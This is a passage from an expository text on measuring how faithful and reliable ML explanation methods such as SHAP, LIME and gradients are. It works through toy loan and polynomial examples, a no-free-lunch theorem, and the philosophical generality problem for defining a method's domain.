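Narrowing the range an explanation covers makes it more reliable because it has to hold for fewer inputs, but a reader may need the wider range. Wachter and colleagues compare this to a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is good enough for a short trip, but on a long one the roads may double back. They fitted straight lines to one curve around the same input over several ranges, and some of the lines rose while others fell. The line that matched the curve exactly around the input predicted a score of −10 at an input value of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5.

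The criterion can itself be a rate. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation's F-score as the share of points around the input at which the surrogate and the model differ by less than a user-specified amount. For $x^3$ at $x_0 = 1$, with the original range and tolerance, the tangent's F-score is about 0.58. Counting faithful explanations then requires a second cut-off, a minimum F-score.

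### Probabilities at one input and averages over many

Tangents suit smooth curves. For classifiers, and for explanations that are more like rules, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two probabilities. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation that the method gives for input $x$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs that arise in practice. *Consistency* at $x$ is the chance that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction:

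$$m^c(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr].$$

*Sufficiency* at $x$ is the chance that another input gets the same prediction if the explanation is true of it, whether or not the method gave it that explanation:

$$m^s(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim \mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\bigr].$$

In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency is computed over the other photographs that received this explanation, and sufficiency over all the other photographs with a zebra in them. Averaging each quantity over $\mu$ gives a score for the whole method.

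The loan model shows how much sufficiency and consistency can differ. Suppose that all sixteen combinations of the four problems are equally common. Four of them include both a delinquency and many inquiries, and the lender refuses only one of those four, the applicant with every problem. A notice that lists the delinquency and the inquiries therefore has a sufficiency of 1/4. A notice that lists the short history and the high utilisation has a sufficiency of 3/4. Both notices have a consistency of 1, as would one that listed the colour of the applicant's car, because the lender sends notices only to people it refuses.

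Consistency is a weak test for SHAP as well. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is always perfectly consistent. Its values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same values must have the same output. SHAP would pass this test even if a reader drew entirely wrong conclusions from the individual values.

To see how the measures behave in practice, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative and compared four ways of highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors, which searches for a condition under which the prediction rarely changes, scored 0.54 and 0.61. Always highlighting the first word of the review, which ignores the model completely, still scored 0.37 and 0.48, so a score of about 0.5 does not show that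 a method is half right.

Their fourth method highlighted every word. By definition its consistency and sufficiency are both 1, but the estimates were 0 because no two reviews were identical and the estimator assigns 0 to any explanation that appears only once. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this problem can be impossible to fix by constructing two methods, one with scores of 1 and the other with scores of 0.5, that give identical explanations on any finite sample. Even when the scores can be estimated, it can take a lot of data. When they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves to explain its own predictions, the explanations were perfect, but the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

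The ranking of methods can also depend on $\mu$. In the same work, Dasgupta and colleagues split census records into two populations, one with most of the high earners and one with most of the low earners. Of the four methods they tested, Anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.934), and SHAP, with its values coarsened so that some would repeat, had the highest in the other (0.885). They advise checking an explanation method on the population it will serve before deploying it.

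### Must every explanation method fail somewhere?

Researchers often treat faithfulness as all or nothing, and refute a method by finding a case it gets wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this is unproductive. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information.
2. Because it loses information, the explanation and the reasoning will differ on some inputs.
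3. A critic who looks for a counterexample to any method can therefore expect to find one.
4. A result that critics can obtain against every method tells users little about which methods are good enough to use.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) conclude that researchers need a way to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful", and suggest two ways to grade faithfulness. A method might be faithful for some models and tasks, such as classifying film reviews, but not for others, such as answering questions. It might also be faithful in some regions of the input space, so that people could rely on it there.

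The step from 1 to 2 is doubtful. Jacovi and Goldberg support it with the pigeonhole principle. There are more possible reasoning processes than short explanations, so some different processes must share an explanation. But a shared explanation can be true of both processes. "Short history, high utilisation and a delinquency" explains the refusal of an applicant with those three problems, who scores 7, and also of the applicant with all four, who scores 9.5.

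*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls that explanation a *sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. It has no exceptions, even though it leaves out the inquiries. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes an algorithm for computing such explanations. The algorithm starts from the complete input and tries to drop features one at a time, keeping a feature if dropping it would allow changes outside the explanation to alter the predicted class. The resulting explanation is true but incomplete, because it guarantees the class but gives no information about the model's confidence. In the loan example, it would not show whether the applicant scored 7 or 9.5.

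Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws the same inference more bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is right for explanations as Rudin defines them, which are separate models that are supposed to replicate most of the original's behaviour. If such a surrogate is presented as matching the model everywhere, it is wrong wherever the two differ. The inference doesn't extend to a rationale whose only claim is that certain facts were enough.

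Jacovi and Goldberg's second step works if we assume that the format is too short for the claim, because losing information then makes the explanation false. For example, no two of the four problems add up to more than 5.5. If a notice has room for only two reasons and states that they were enough to guarantee refusal, it will therefore be false for every applicant the lender refuses.

Claims without exceptions therefore tend to be long. Bassan and colleagues report that critics find strict sufficient reasons too large to be informative, and that the problem is worse for global ones, which must work for every input. For the loan model, the only global sufficient reason is all four features. The usual remedy is to require the prediction to hold with probability at least $\delta$. A set of features $S$ is then a $\delta$-sufficient reason for the prediction at $x$ if

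$$\Pr_{z \sim \mu}\bigl[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge \delta,$$

where $z_S = x_S$ means that $z$ has the same values as $x$ on the features in $S$. Setting $\delta = 1$ brings back the strict version when every combination of values has some chance of occurring. For the refused applicant, short history and high utilisation together pass at $\delta = 0.75$, because they lead to refusal in three of the four possible combinations with the other problems.

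The global version of this test averages the probability over all inputs. History and utilisation score about 0.91 on it, but that figure overstates their contribution, because naming no features already scores about 0.70. The lender approves thirteen of the sixteen applications, so two applications picked at random get the same decision about 70% of the time.

An explanation can also avoid being false by giving almost no information. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network responded to. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. Both might accurately show which parts the network responded to, but neither would explain why it chose one label over the other.

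Despite these objections, grading still suits most popular methods. They produce attributions or surrogates, which will usually be wrong about a complicated model in some cases, so a grade is more informative than a verdict of "unfaithful". Methods that offer a guarantee should instead be judged on whether they meet it.

### When one counterexample matters

If a method is claimed to give sufficient reasons that have no exceptions, a single exception refutes the claim. Someone who relied on the claim would want to know about the exception, however rare it was.

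A counterexample to a method without a guarantee is most useful when it shows why the method fails. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss a model with two yes-or-no features. It returns 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, it returns 3/2 if feature 2 is present and −1/2 if not. When both features are present, the output is 1 and can change only if feature 1 changes. Yet for this input, with all four possible inputs equally likely, SHAP gives feature 1 a value of 0 and feature 2 a value of 1/4.

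Revealing feature 1 first raises the expected output from its average of 3/4 to 1, a gain of 1/4. Revealing it after feature 2 lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a loss of 1/4. The two effects cancel, giving feature 1 a value of zero. This could happen in any model where a feature raises the expected output in some orders and lowers it in others, so a value of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the feature didn't matter.

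It doesn't show an error in the SHAP calculation. The two values add up to 1/4, which is the amount by which the output exceeds the average, as SHAP's definition requires. Létoffé and colleagues consider that definition flawed and propose a replacement based on sufficient reasons. A defender of SHAP could reasonably answer that it divides up the difference from the average and was never a test of relevance. But many people probably read a chart of SHAP values as a ranking of what mattered.

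The example also doesn't show how often such misreadings would occur. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports how many pairs of features SHAP put in the wrong order, and only 3.53% of instances had no such errors. This is a demanding standard, since an instance fails if even one pair is misplaced, and it doesn't measure how serious the mistakes were. Still, a user deciding whether to trust SHAP's rankings learns more from that figure than from another constructed example.

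### Two methods that trade places

How often a method errs is only one measure of how good it is. Suppose method A always has an error of 0.1, while method B has no error in 90% of cases and an error of 0.8 in the other 10%.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.1 | 0.08 | B |
| Mean squared error | 0.01 | 0.064 | A |
| Worst error | 0.1 | 0.8 | A |
| Reliability at a tolerance of 0.05 | 0% | 90% | B |
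| Reliability at a tolerance of 0.2 | 100% | 90% | A |
| Reliability at a tolerance of 0.8 | 100% | 100% | Tie |

Squaring the errors, as infidelity does, reverses the ranking on average error because it penalises B's rare large mistakes more heavily. If reliability is instead measured by how often the error stays within a tolerance, B is more reliable at any tolerance below 0.1, and A is more reliable from 0.1 up to 0.8.

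Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose a threshold over an average because an average can't distinguish terrible explanations at a few inputs from mediocre explanations at many. But a threshold hides things too. If B's large errors were 0.3 instead of 0.8, its reliability at a tolerance of 0.2 would still be 90%. It is better to report reliability at every tolerance, as a curve. The curve also contains the mean error, since for any method whose errors are never negative

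$$\mathbb{E}[\text{err}] = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - \text{Rel}(\varepsilon)\bigr)\,d\varepsilon.$$

For B, the share of failures is 0.1 at every tolerance from 0 up to 0.8, which gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The worst error is the smallest tolerance at which the curve reaches 100%, ignoring errors with probability zero.

The curve doesn't show *coverage*, meaning how many cases each explanation applies to. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure this by the probability that a random case falls inside the explanation's region. An explanation whose region contains only the input can have zero loss, but they call it worthless because it reveals nothing beyond the output. An explanation that covers every case has to replace the whole model. They don't specify an ideal size, and they treat coverage as a property of an explanation, not a mark of its quality. In the tangent example, reducing the range from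 0.5 to 0.25 raised reliability from 1/6 to 1 but lowered coverage. A range of 0.5 covers half of all inputs when $x_0$ is near the middle, while a range of 0.25 covers at most a quarter.

A reader who applies an explanation beyond its region faces a different error rate. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits an explanation's overall error $F$ into two parts. If $A$ is the event that a case falls inside the region, $R$ the expected error there and $\ell$ the error on a single case, then

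$$F = \Pr[A]\,R + \Pr[\bar{A}]\;\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \bar{A}].$$

A low $R$ does not limit the second term. If the region covers 10% of cases, with an average error of 0.02 inside and 0.5 outside, the overall error is about 0.45. One person could truthfully call this explanation excellent and another could call it poor, depending on which cases each had in mind.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

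Oh and Jin use "faithful enough" in the spirit of the philosopher Catherine Elgin's "true enough". On this view, whether a representation is acceptable depends on the larger argument or theory in which it appears. This rules out a universal threshold but doesn't explain how to find the right one for a particular use.

When someone will act on an explanation, costs and benefits can provide a rough threshold. Let $b$ be the benefit of acting on a faithful explanation, $c$ the cost of acting on an unfaithful one, and $p$ the method's reliability. Acting is worthwhile on average when $pb > (1-p)c$, or

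$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}.$$

For an engineer looking for a fault in a model, a reliability above 1/11, or about 9%, is enough if a good lead saves ten hours and a false one wastes an hour. For a clinician who uses explanations to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, the threshold is 99% if a false explanation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good. A method that is reliable enough for the engineer could easily be dangerous for the clinician.

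This calculation assumes that every failure is equally bad and that gains in some cases can make up for losses in others. US law on refusal notices doesn't allow such offsetting. As Shanklin and colleagues report, the official interpretation requires that for credit scoring systems "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". It mentions no acceptable error rate. A lender that sends 100,000 notices using a method with 99% reliability sends about 1,000 wrong ones, each to an applicant who was entitled to an accurate notice.

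The distribution of errors also matters, because legislators intended the notices to discourage discrimination. Their theory was that creditors who must explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate. If the 1% of false notices all went to applicants whom the model had refused because of a protected characteristic, the method would still be 99% reliable, but it would be useless for discouraging discrimination. A regulator should therefore ask for reliability within particular groups and kinds of decision as well as overall.

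*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proposes cut-offs based on a score for how well different models agree on the explanation of an input. It recommends reporting the explanation when the score is above 0.7 and flagging uncertainty when it is below 0.5. In a test that scored agreement among four models and then checked a fifth, explanations above 0.7 had an 89.2% chance of matching the fifth model's, and those below 0.5 had a 34.1% chance. The cut-offs come from the spread of scores in one set of experiments, where 0.7 marked the top quarter, and the paper advises care in applying them elsewhere. The score measures agreement between models, so an explanation above 0.7 might not be faithful to the model the lender uses. A cut-off set at the top quarter also doesn't reflect how much harm a wrong explanation would do.

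Users also need to know where a method fails, which even a well-chosen threshold leaves out. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which is false but good enough for much everyday engineering. Engineers can use it safely because they know it breaks down at very large and very small scales, and when they need high precision, as with GPS satellites, which have to account for general relativity. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. If users of method B could recognise the 10% of cases in which it fails, they could ignore its explanations there and have perfect ones everywhere else. Otherwise, every explanation it gives has a one-in-ten risk of an error of 0.8.

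### Does grading excuse bad methods?

Rudin's main objection to imperfect explanations is that even a 90% success rate is too low. Rudin argues that if one explanation in ten is false and nobody knows which, people can't trust any of them, and so can't trust the model either. On this view, describing reliability as a matter of degree makes an unacceptable failure rate sound acceptable.

Rudin's 90% covers both a surrogate that agrees with the model's predictions 90% of the time and a method whose explanations are correct 90% of the time. Rudin's example shows that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because those features are correlated with race, a surrogate could match most of the predictions while giving race as the reason. Every explanation that cited race would then misdescribe what the model computed.

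When the 90% really is a rate of correct explanations, the objection is too general. The engineer in the earlier example would be glad to have such a method, because checking a lead takes little effort. The objection is much stronger when users can't detect the failures and each one does serious harm, as with a parole decision. It is also stronger when a readable model would predict equally well, which Rudin argues is often the case for data with meaningful features. A lender whose risk score is a short formula with four features has no reason to accept a 10% error rate in explanations, because the formula shows how each score was calculated. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that researchers should test the claim that a model is inherently interpretable in the same way as any other explanation.

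Grading reliability creates opportunities for abuse. The tangent method has a reliability of 1/6 on $x^3$, but its seller could truthfully advertise 100% by raising the tolerance to 0.875, cutting the range to 0.25, or testing only inputs between −1/6 and 1/6. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the criterion, tolerance and domain before the test, for reasons that come from the intended use, and publishing them with the result. A comparison with a trivial method also helps. Anchors' sufficiency of 0.61 on film reviews is more informative beside the 0.48 for highlighting the first word.

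With those safeguards, a graded notion of reliability can count more strongly against a bad method than an all-or-nothing one. A single counterexample to the tangent method on $x^3$ would not rule out that the method nearly always works, but a reliability of 1/6 shows that it usually fails.

It is less certain whether published grades protect users. Han and colleagues showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students made-up explanations of image classifications, each with a very low or very high F-score. When the doctors judged explanations of chest X-rays, their trust in a model depended on whether the highlighted regions matched what they knew about the disease. The students, who lacked that knowledge, tended to go by the F-score, though not all the results for them were statistically significant.

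## The intended domain of a method

Changing only the distribution $D$ of models and inputs reduced the tangent method's reliability on $x^3$ from 1/6 to 0. Saying that a method is 90% reliable therefore means little without saying which cases the figure covers.

### What a domain restricts

A complete description of a domain specifies the class of models, the task and the region of inputs, which together determine $D$. It also specifies the changes to an input whose effects the explanation must predict and the kind of claim the explanation makes, which determine what the error function has to measure.

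If the model can be any smooth function, a local explanation may carry no information about its behaviour elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for gradients. Suppose we know a model's gradient at $x_0$ and want to learn about its outputs at $n$ other inputs. Take any smooth function, with whatever outputs we like at those inputs. We can smoothly reshape it inside a ball around $x_0$ that contains none of them, so that it has the known gradient at $x_0$. Its outputs at the $n$ inputs don't change, so any outputs there are consistent with the gradient. The gradient becomes informative if we suitably restrict the models. For example, if the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the tangent at $x_0$ is off by at most $h^2$ at a distance $h$. For every such model, the error is therefore at most 0.25 within a distance of 0.5 from $x_0$.

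The same kind of explanation can need to be read differently depending on the model's task. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, discusses heatmaps laid over medical images. A heatmap can highlight the regions that contributed to a model's label for a whole image. But if the model labels every pixel separately, for example to outline an organ, the heatmap would have to explain all of those decisions.

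For the loan model, it is useful to restrict inputs to applicants with a long credit history. The joint penalty for short history and high utilisation never applies to them, so their score is a plain sum that an attribution can describe exactly. The explanation might also be restricted to changes that correct one problem at a time, since the list of single effects (4, 4, 3, 2.5) failed once corrections could be combined.

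The easiest restrictions to overlook are those on the kind of claim a method can support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, matched three kinds of explanation to four questions that a credit applicant might ask. SHAP values can show which features mattered most and whether each raised or lowered the score. They can't show what would happen if a feature increased, or what to change to reach a target score. A counterfactual can show only what to change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) separates claims by their subject, which may be the model, the data sample, the population behind the sample, or real-world causes. Faithfulness to the model is enough for claims about the model. A claim about the population must also hold on data outside the sample, and a causal claim needs causal evidence, such as the result of an intervention.

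### One template for eight methods

Many methods have a restriction on changes built into their formulas. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed this for eight popular ones, including LIME, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that fits a weighted linear model. All eight carry out what they call *local function approximation*:

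$$g^* = \underset{g \in \mathcal{G}}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\,\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, and $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x_0$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ called the *neighbourhood*. The loss $\ell$ measures how far a simple model $g$ is from $f$ at the changed input, and the explanation $g^*$ is the simple model with the lowest average loss. In all eight methods $\mathcal{G}$ consists of weighted sums of the features, so the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

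| Method | Neighbourhood of $x_0$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $x_0 + \xi$, with normally distributed noise whose spread shrinks to zero | Squared difference in slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x_0$, with $\xi$ a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Squared difference in slopes |
| LIME | $x_0$ with random features switched off, giving more weight to copies close to the original | Squared difference in outputs |

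The gradient's row follows from the fact that the slope of a weighted sum is its list of weights $w$. The average loss is therefore $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w \rVert^2$, and the $w$ that minimises it is the average slope, $\mathbb{E}\,\nabla f(x_0 + \xi)$. With a fixed amount of noise, this is SmoothGrad, and as the noise shrinks to zero it becomes the gradient at $x_0$.

Han and colleagues use the template to explain why methods often disagree about the same prediction. Two explanations can give different numbers even when each is accurate for the changes it was fitted to. This account doesn't extend to some popular methods that don't fit the template, such as Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps for image classifiers.

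### The no-free-lunch theorem

An explanation fitted to one neighbourhood may fail on another, and Han and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all inputs, and define the distance from the model to the class of explanations as

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\,\ell(f, g, x).$$

The quantity $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the smallest worst-case error that any explanation in the class $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. By the theorem, however accurate an explanation $g^*$ of the model $f$ is on its own neighbourhood around $x_0$, there is another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

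To prove it, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the input where $g^*$ has its largest error, and take the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$ as the new neighbourhood. It contains $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the largest error on it is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g^*, x) \;\ge\; \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \ell(f, g, x) = d(f, \mathcal{G}).$$

The inequality holds because $g^*$ is in $\mathcal{G}$, and no explanation in $\mathcal{G}$ has a worst error below the minimum. If the features are binary, the points between the two ends aren't possible inputs, but a neighbourhood containing only the ends also works.

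If we explain $f(x) = x^2$ with straight lines for inputs from 0 to 2 and measure error by the absolute difference, the line with the smallest maximum error is $2x - 0.5$. It is off by 0.5 at 0, 1 and 2, so $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 0.5$. The tangent at 1, $2x - 1$, is exact there but off by 1 at both ends.

| Inputs covered | Worst error of the tangent at 1 | Worst error of $2x - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
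| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the tangent is faithful on the narrow range at a tolerance of 0.3, and only the other line is faithful on the whole range at a tolerance of 0.6.

The theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of $d$, and its implications are easy to overstate. An explanation can still be accurate on the neighbourhood it was made for, where the tangent's error is at most 0.25. Failures may also be rare, because the theorem concerns the largest error, which a single input can cause. An error at an input that never occurs in practice doesn't reduce a method's reliability.

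The bound can also be too small to matter. With a tolerance of 0.5, the line $2x - 0.5$ is a faithful explanation of $x^2$ on the whole range, and the theorem allows this. If the model itself belongs to $\mathcal{G}$, then $d$ is zero and the theorem has no force. Whether a given $d$ is small enough depends on the claim. For the loan model $d$ is 1, and a weighted sum that achieves it is

$$-1 + 2 \times \text{history} + 2 \times \text{utilisation} + 3 \times \text{delinquency} + 2.5 \times \text{inquiries}.$$

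It is never more than 1 point from the true score, but it gives the wrong decision for four of the sixteen possible applications.

Finally, the theorem is about a fixed explanation, so a method that fits a new explanation for each neighbourhood could do well on all of them. Han and colleagues note that once someone specifies the neighbourhood and the loss, the best explanation is the one that the template produces. Anyone looking for the best explanation therefore needs to state the neighbourhood first.

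Their experiments show that this choice affects published rankings of methods. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering these should barely change the prediction. LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods did best when the researchers replaced the features with zero, but plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise. They found the same pattern with other models and with a dataset of credit applications.

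### Model recovery as a guide to choice

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a sanity check called *model recovery*. If the model being explained is simple enough to belong to $\mathcal{G}$, the method should return exactly that model for some setting of its noise.

Suppose a lender's score is 0.05 times the utilisation percentage plus 3 times the number of missed payments. For an applicant with 90% utilisation and one missed payment, the plain gradient returns the weights, 0.05 and 3, so it passes the test. Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP, measuring from a baseline of zero, return each weight multiplied by the applicant's value, 4.5 and 3, so they fail. However, 4.5 correctly measures how far the score would fall if utilisation dropped to zero. The test therefore favours methods that report the effect of one more unit, and a user who wants to know about contributions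 has no reason to reject the others for failing it.

A more serious failure can occur when a method only switches a feature on or off. For the model $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and the input 1, such a method compares $f(1)$ with $f(0)$. Both are zero, so it assigns the feature no effect, although the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$. Extra sampling cannot help, because the method never evaluates the model between 0 and 1.

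Han and colleagues recommend gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME (a version of LIME that adds continuous noise) for continuous features, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion (removing one feature at a time) for yes-or-no features. For features that take several separate values, such as a count of missed payments, they consider none of the eight methods suitable and suggest designing a new one from the template. This advice is sensible for ruling methods out, but the test only uses models that could serve as their own explanations, so passing it doesn't show how a method will perform on a complicated model.

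### The generality problem

A single explanation belongs to many possible domains, even when the method, model and criterion are fixed. Suppose a SHAP explanation of the loan model, with a problem-free applicant as the reference, counts as faithful if each value is within 1 point of the effect of correcting that problem alone. The explanation then fails whenever an applicant has both a short history and high utilisation, and succeeds otherwise. If all sixteen combinations of problems are equally common, the method's reliability is 75% over all applications, 40% over applications with three or more problems, and 0% over refused applications. The applicant with all four problems belongs to all three groups, so any of these figures could be given as the reliability of that applicant's explanation.

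Philosophers know this as the *generality problem*. It arose as an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. That exact sequence of events happens only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only types of process have success rates, and this sequence belongs to countless types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognising a maple by its leaves is more so. Smith is also identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window, and that type of process is generally unreliable.

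Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give plausible verdicts, and to keep the idea that reliability is what justifies beliefs. They rule out choosing a type case by case to fit the desired verdict. They compare this to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding what made a horse suitable after seeing which one won.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes several replies, one of which uses psychology to pick the type. In James Beebe's version, the relevant type is the broadest class of cases that use the same procedure and that no further fact divides into groups with different success rates. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this either fails to pick out one type or makes reliability equivalent to truth. In the loan model, if we keep dividing the applications by facts that affect SHAP's success, we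 end with applicants who have both a short history and high utilisation, where its reliability is 0%, and everyone else, where it is 100%. SHAP is then reliable for a group exactly when its explanations there are faithful.

Another reply uses the types that ordinary people name. In experiments by Martin Jönsson, people who watched characters reach conclusions tended to choose the same verb to describe how the characters reached them. For an explanation method, the equivalent would probably be "SHAP", which is too broad to distinguish the 75% from the 0%. Conee and Feldman also object that everyday types are too broad, since a hasty glance can tell someone that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has.

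A third group of philosophers hold that context determines the type. Conee and Feldman object that when someone says "Smith knows that there is a maple tree nearby", usually nothing in the conversation picks out a type. This objection is weaker for explanation methods, because a lender and an auditor can write down the domain they mean. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly ties the reliability of a computational process to a task and to the kinds of cases in which people use it. For refusal notices, this approach excludes the 75% figure, because the lender sends no notices to approved applicants.

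Alvin Goldman replies that the problem isn't special to theories of knowledge. Someone who watches a friend sink 80% of her basketball shots can call her technique reliable without being able to specify it. That seems right, but the claim still needs a domain. The observer has seen her shoot in one gym, and has little evidence about how she would do outdoors in a strong wind.

None of these replies identifies a single correct domain for every explanation. Reliabilism needs one to determine whether Smith's belief is justified, but an evaluation of an explanation method can report all three figures without contradiction if it states the domain of each.

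### Domains cut to fit the successes

A sceptic can object that if evaluators may choose the domain, any method that has ever given a faithful explanation can be called reliable. Evaluators could define its domain as the cases where its explanations are faithful, which would make its reliability 100%. Even a program that highlights words at random would qualify, so "reliable within its intended domain" would be meaningless.

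The first condition, the safeguard from the previous section, is that evaluators fix the domain before the test. If a first test shows that the tangent method fails on $x^3$ beyond 1/6, its developer can still reasonably narrow the domain and test again on new inputs. But stating the domain first isn't enough, because a developer could say in advance that the method is for "cases in which its explanations are faithful".

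A second condition prevents that trick by requiring that people can check whether a case belongs to the domain without knowing whether the explanation is right. "Inputs between −1/6 and 1/6" and "applicants with a long credit history" both meet this condition. These domains are narrower than a seller might like, but users can apply them.

The domain must also be wide enough to be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg allow that a method might be faithful only on a region as small as a single input, which would be little help with the next one. Whether a domain is wide enough depends on how many of the user's own cases it covers, not on its share of all possible cases. For example, SHAP is 100% reliable for applicants with a long history, who account for half of the sixteen combinations. The lender could state this domain in advance and check from the file whether an applicant belongs to it. But nobody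 in this domain scores above 5.5, so it contains no refused applicants and is useless for refusal notices.

Sometimes no explanation is accurate over a wide region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct data in which two classes lie on concentric circles, or on spheres when there are more features. A straight boundary can't follow the curve over a large region, so a linear explanation there has a large error. Shrinking the region reduces the error, but the share of the data inside it falls exponentially as the number of features grows. The example shows that requiring a wide region can rule out a method altogether, which must be possible if the sceptic's objection is to fail. It doesn't show how often real models have this shape.

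The three conditions still allow a method to count as reliable when it never runs the model. A program could print "short history, high utilisation" every time without running the loan model. For every refused applicant, correcting those two problems would lower the score most, so the program is 100% reliable on the domain of refusals by this model, and that domain meets all three conditions. Conee and Feldman describe a similar case, in which Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that number of notches, Jones's process is perfectly reliable under its narrowest description.

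The program's notices are true, so the 100% is correct. But the program would stop succeeding as soon as the lender retrained the model and the weights changed. A domain that included the models the lender expects to use next year would reveal this. The conditions therefore meet the sceptic's objection, but a domain should also cover whatever is likely to change in use.

### Who sets the domain, and what happens outside it

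Developers know how a method works and where they have tested it, but they benefit from choosing easy cases. Users usually can't test the method themselves, although they know which cases they have and what they want to find out. Lago and colleagues propose a card to accompany each explanation method in a medical device. It would list the audience, the task, the model, how the developers validated the method, and the conditions in which it fails or performs poorly. Users and regulators could then compare the tested domain with the one they need.

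For some uses, the law sets the domain. US lenders must give reasons to every applicant they refuse, so a lender can't exclude difficult refusals from its explanation method's domain and then send those applicants unreliable notices. It would need another method for those cases, or a simpler model. This suggests a reasonable division of labour in which the use determines the domain that matters, the developer reports the domain tested, and, where mistakes are serious, a regulator requires the tested domain to cover the one that matters.

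The measured reliability of an explanation method no longer applies when the method is used outside the domain in which it was tested, though its explanations may still be true. This can happen simply because time passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "temporality problem" for reliabilism, which Matthew Frise illustrates with weather forecasts that are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. A lender's explanations may instead become less reliable if the applicants or the model change after the test.

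Monitoring the model's accuracy may not reveal the drift. Lago and colleagues applied two heatmap methods to a network that detected lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the X-ray dose or rotated the images, the heatmaps changed noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. A changed heatmap could still be faithful, since the network may have processed the altered image differently, but an earlier test at the normal dose wouldn't show whether it was.

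Even when the model and its inputs stay the same, readers can use a method outside its intended domain by drawing a kind of conclusion that the explanation doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an application for a higher credit limit. Four thought a feature's negative SHAP value showed how the score would change if that feature changed. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important for the original score. When the interviewers showed them all three kinds of explanation together, which made the correct answers available, many kept their earlier interpretation, and some thought the new explanations confirmed it. Nine interviews are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

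Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that detects when the current explanation can't answer a question, explains why, and supplies an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 participants, it significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, for both SHAP values and curves showing how the score varies with one feature.

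## Finding the region in which an explanation holds

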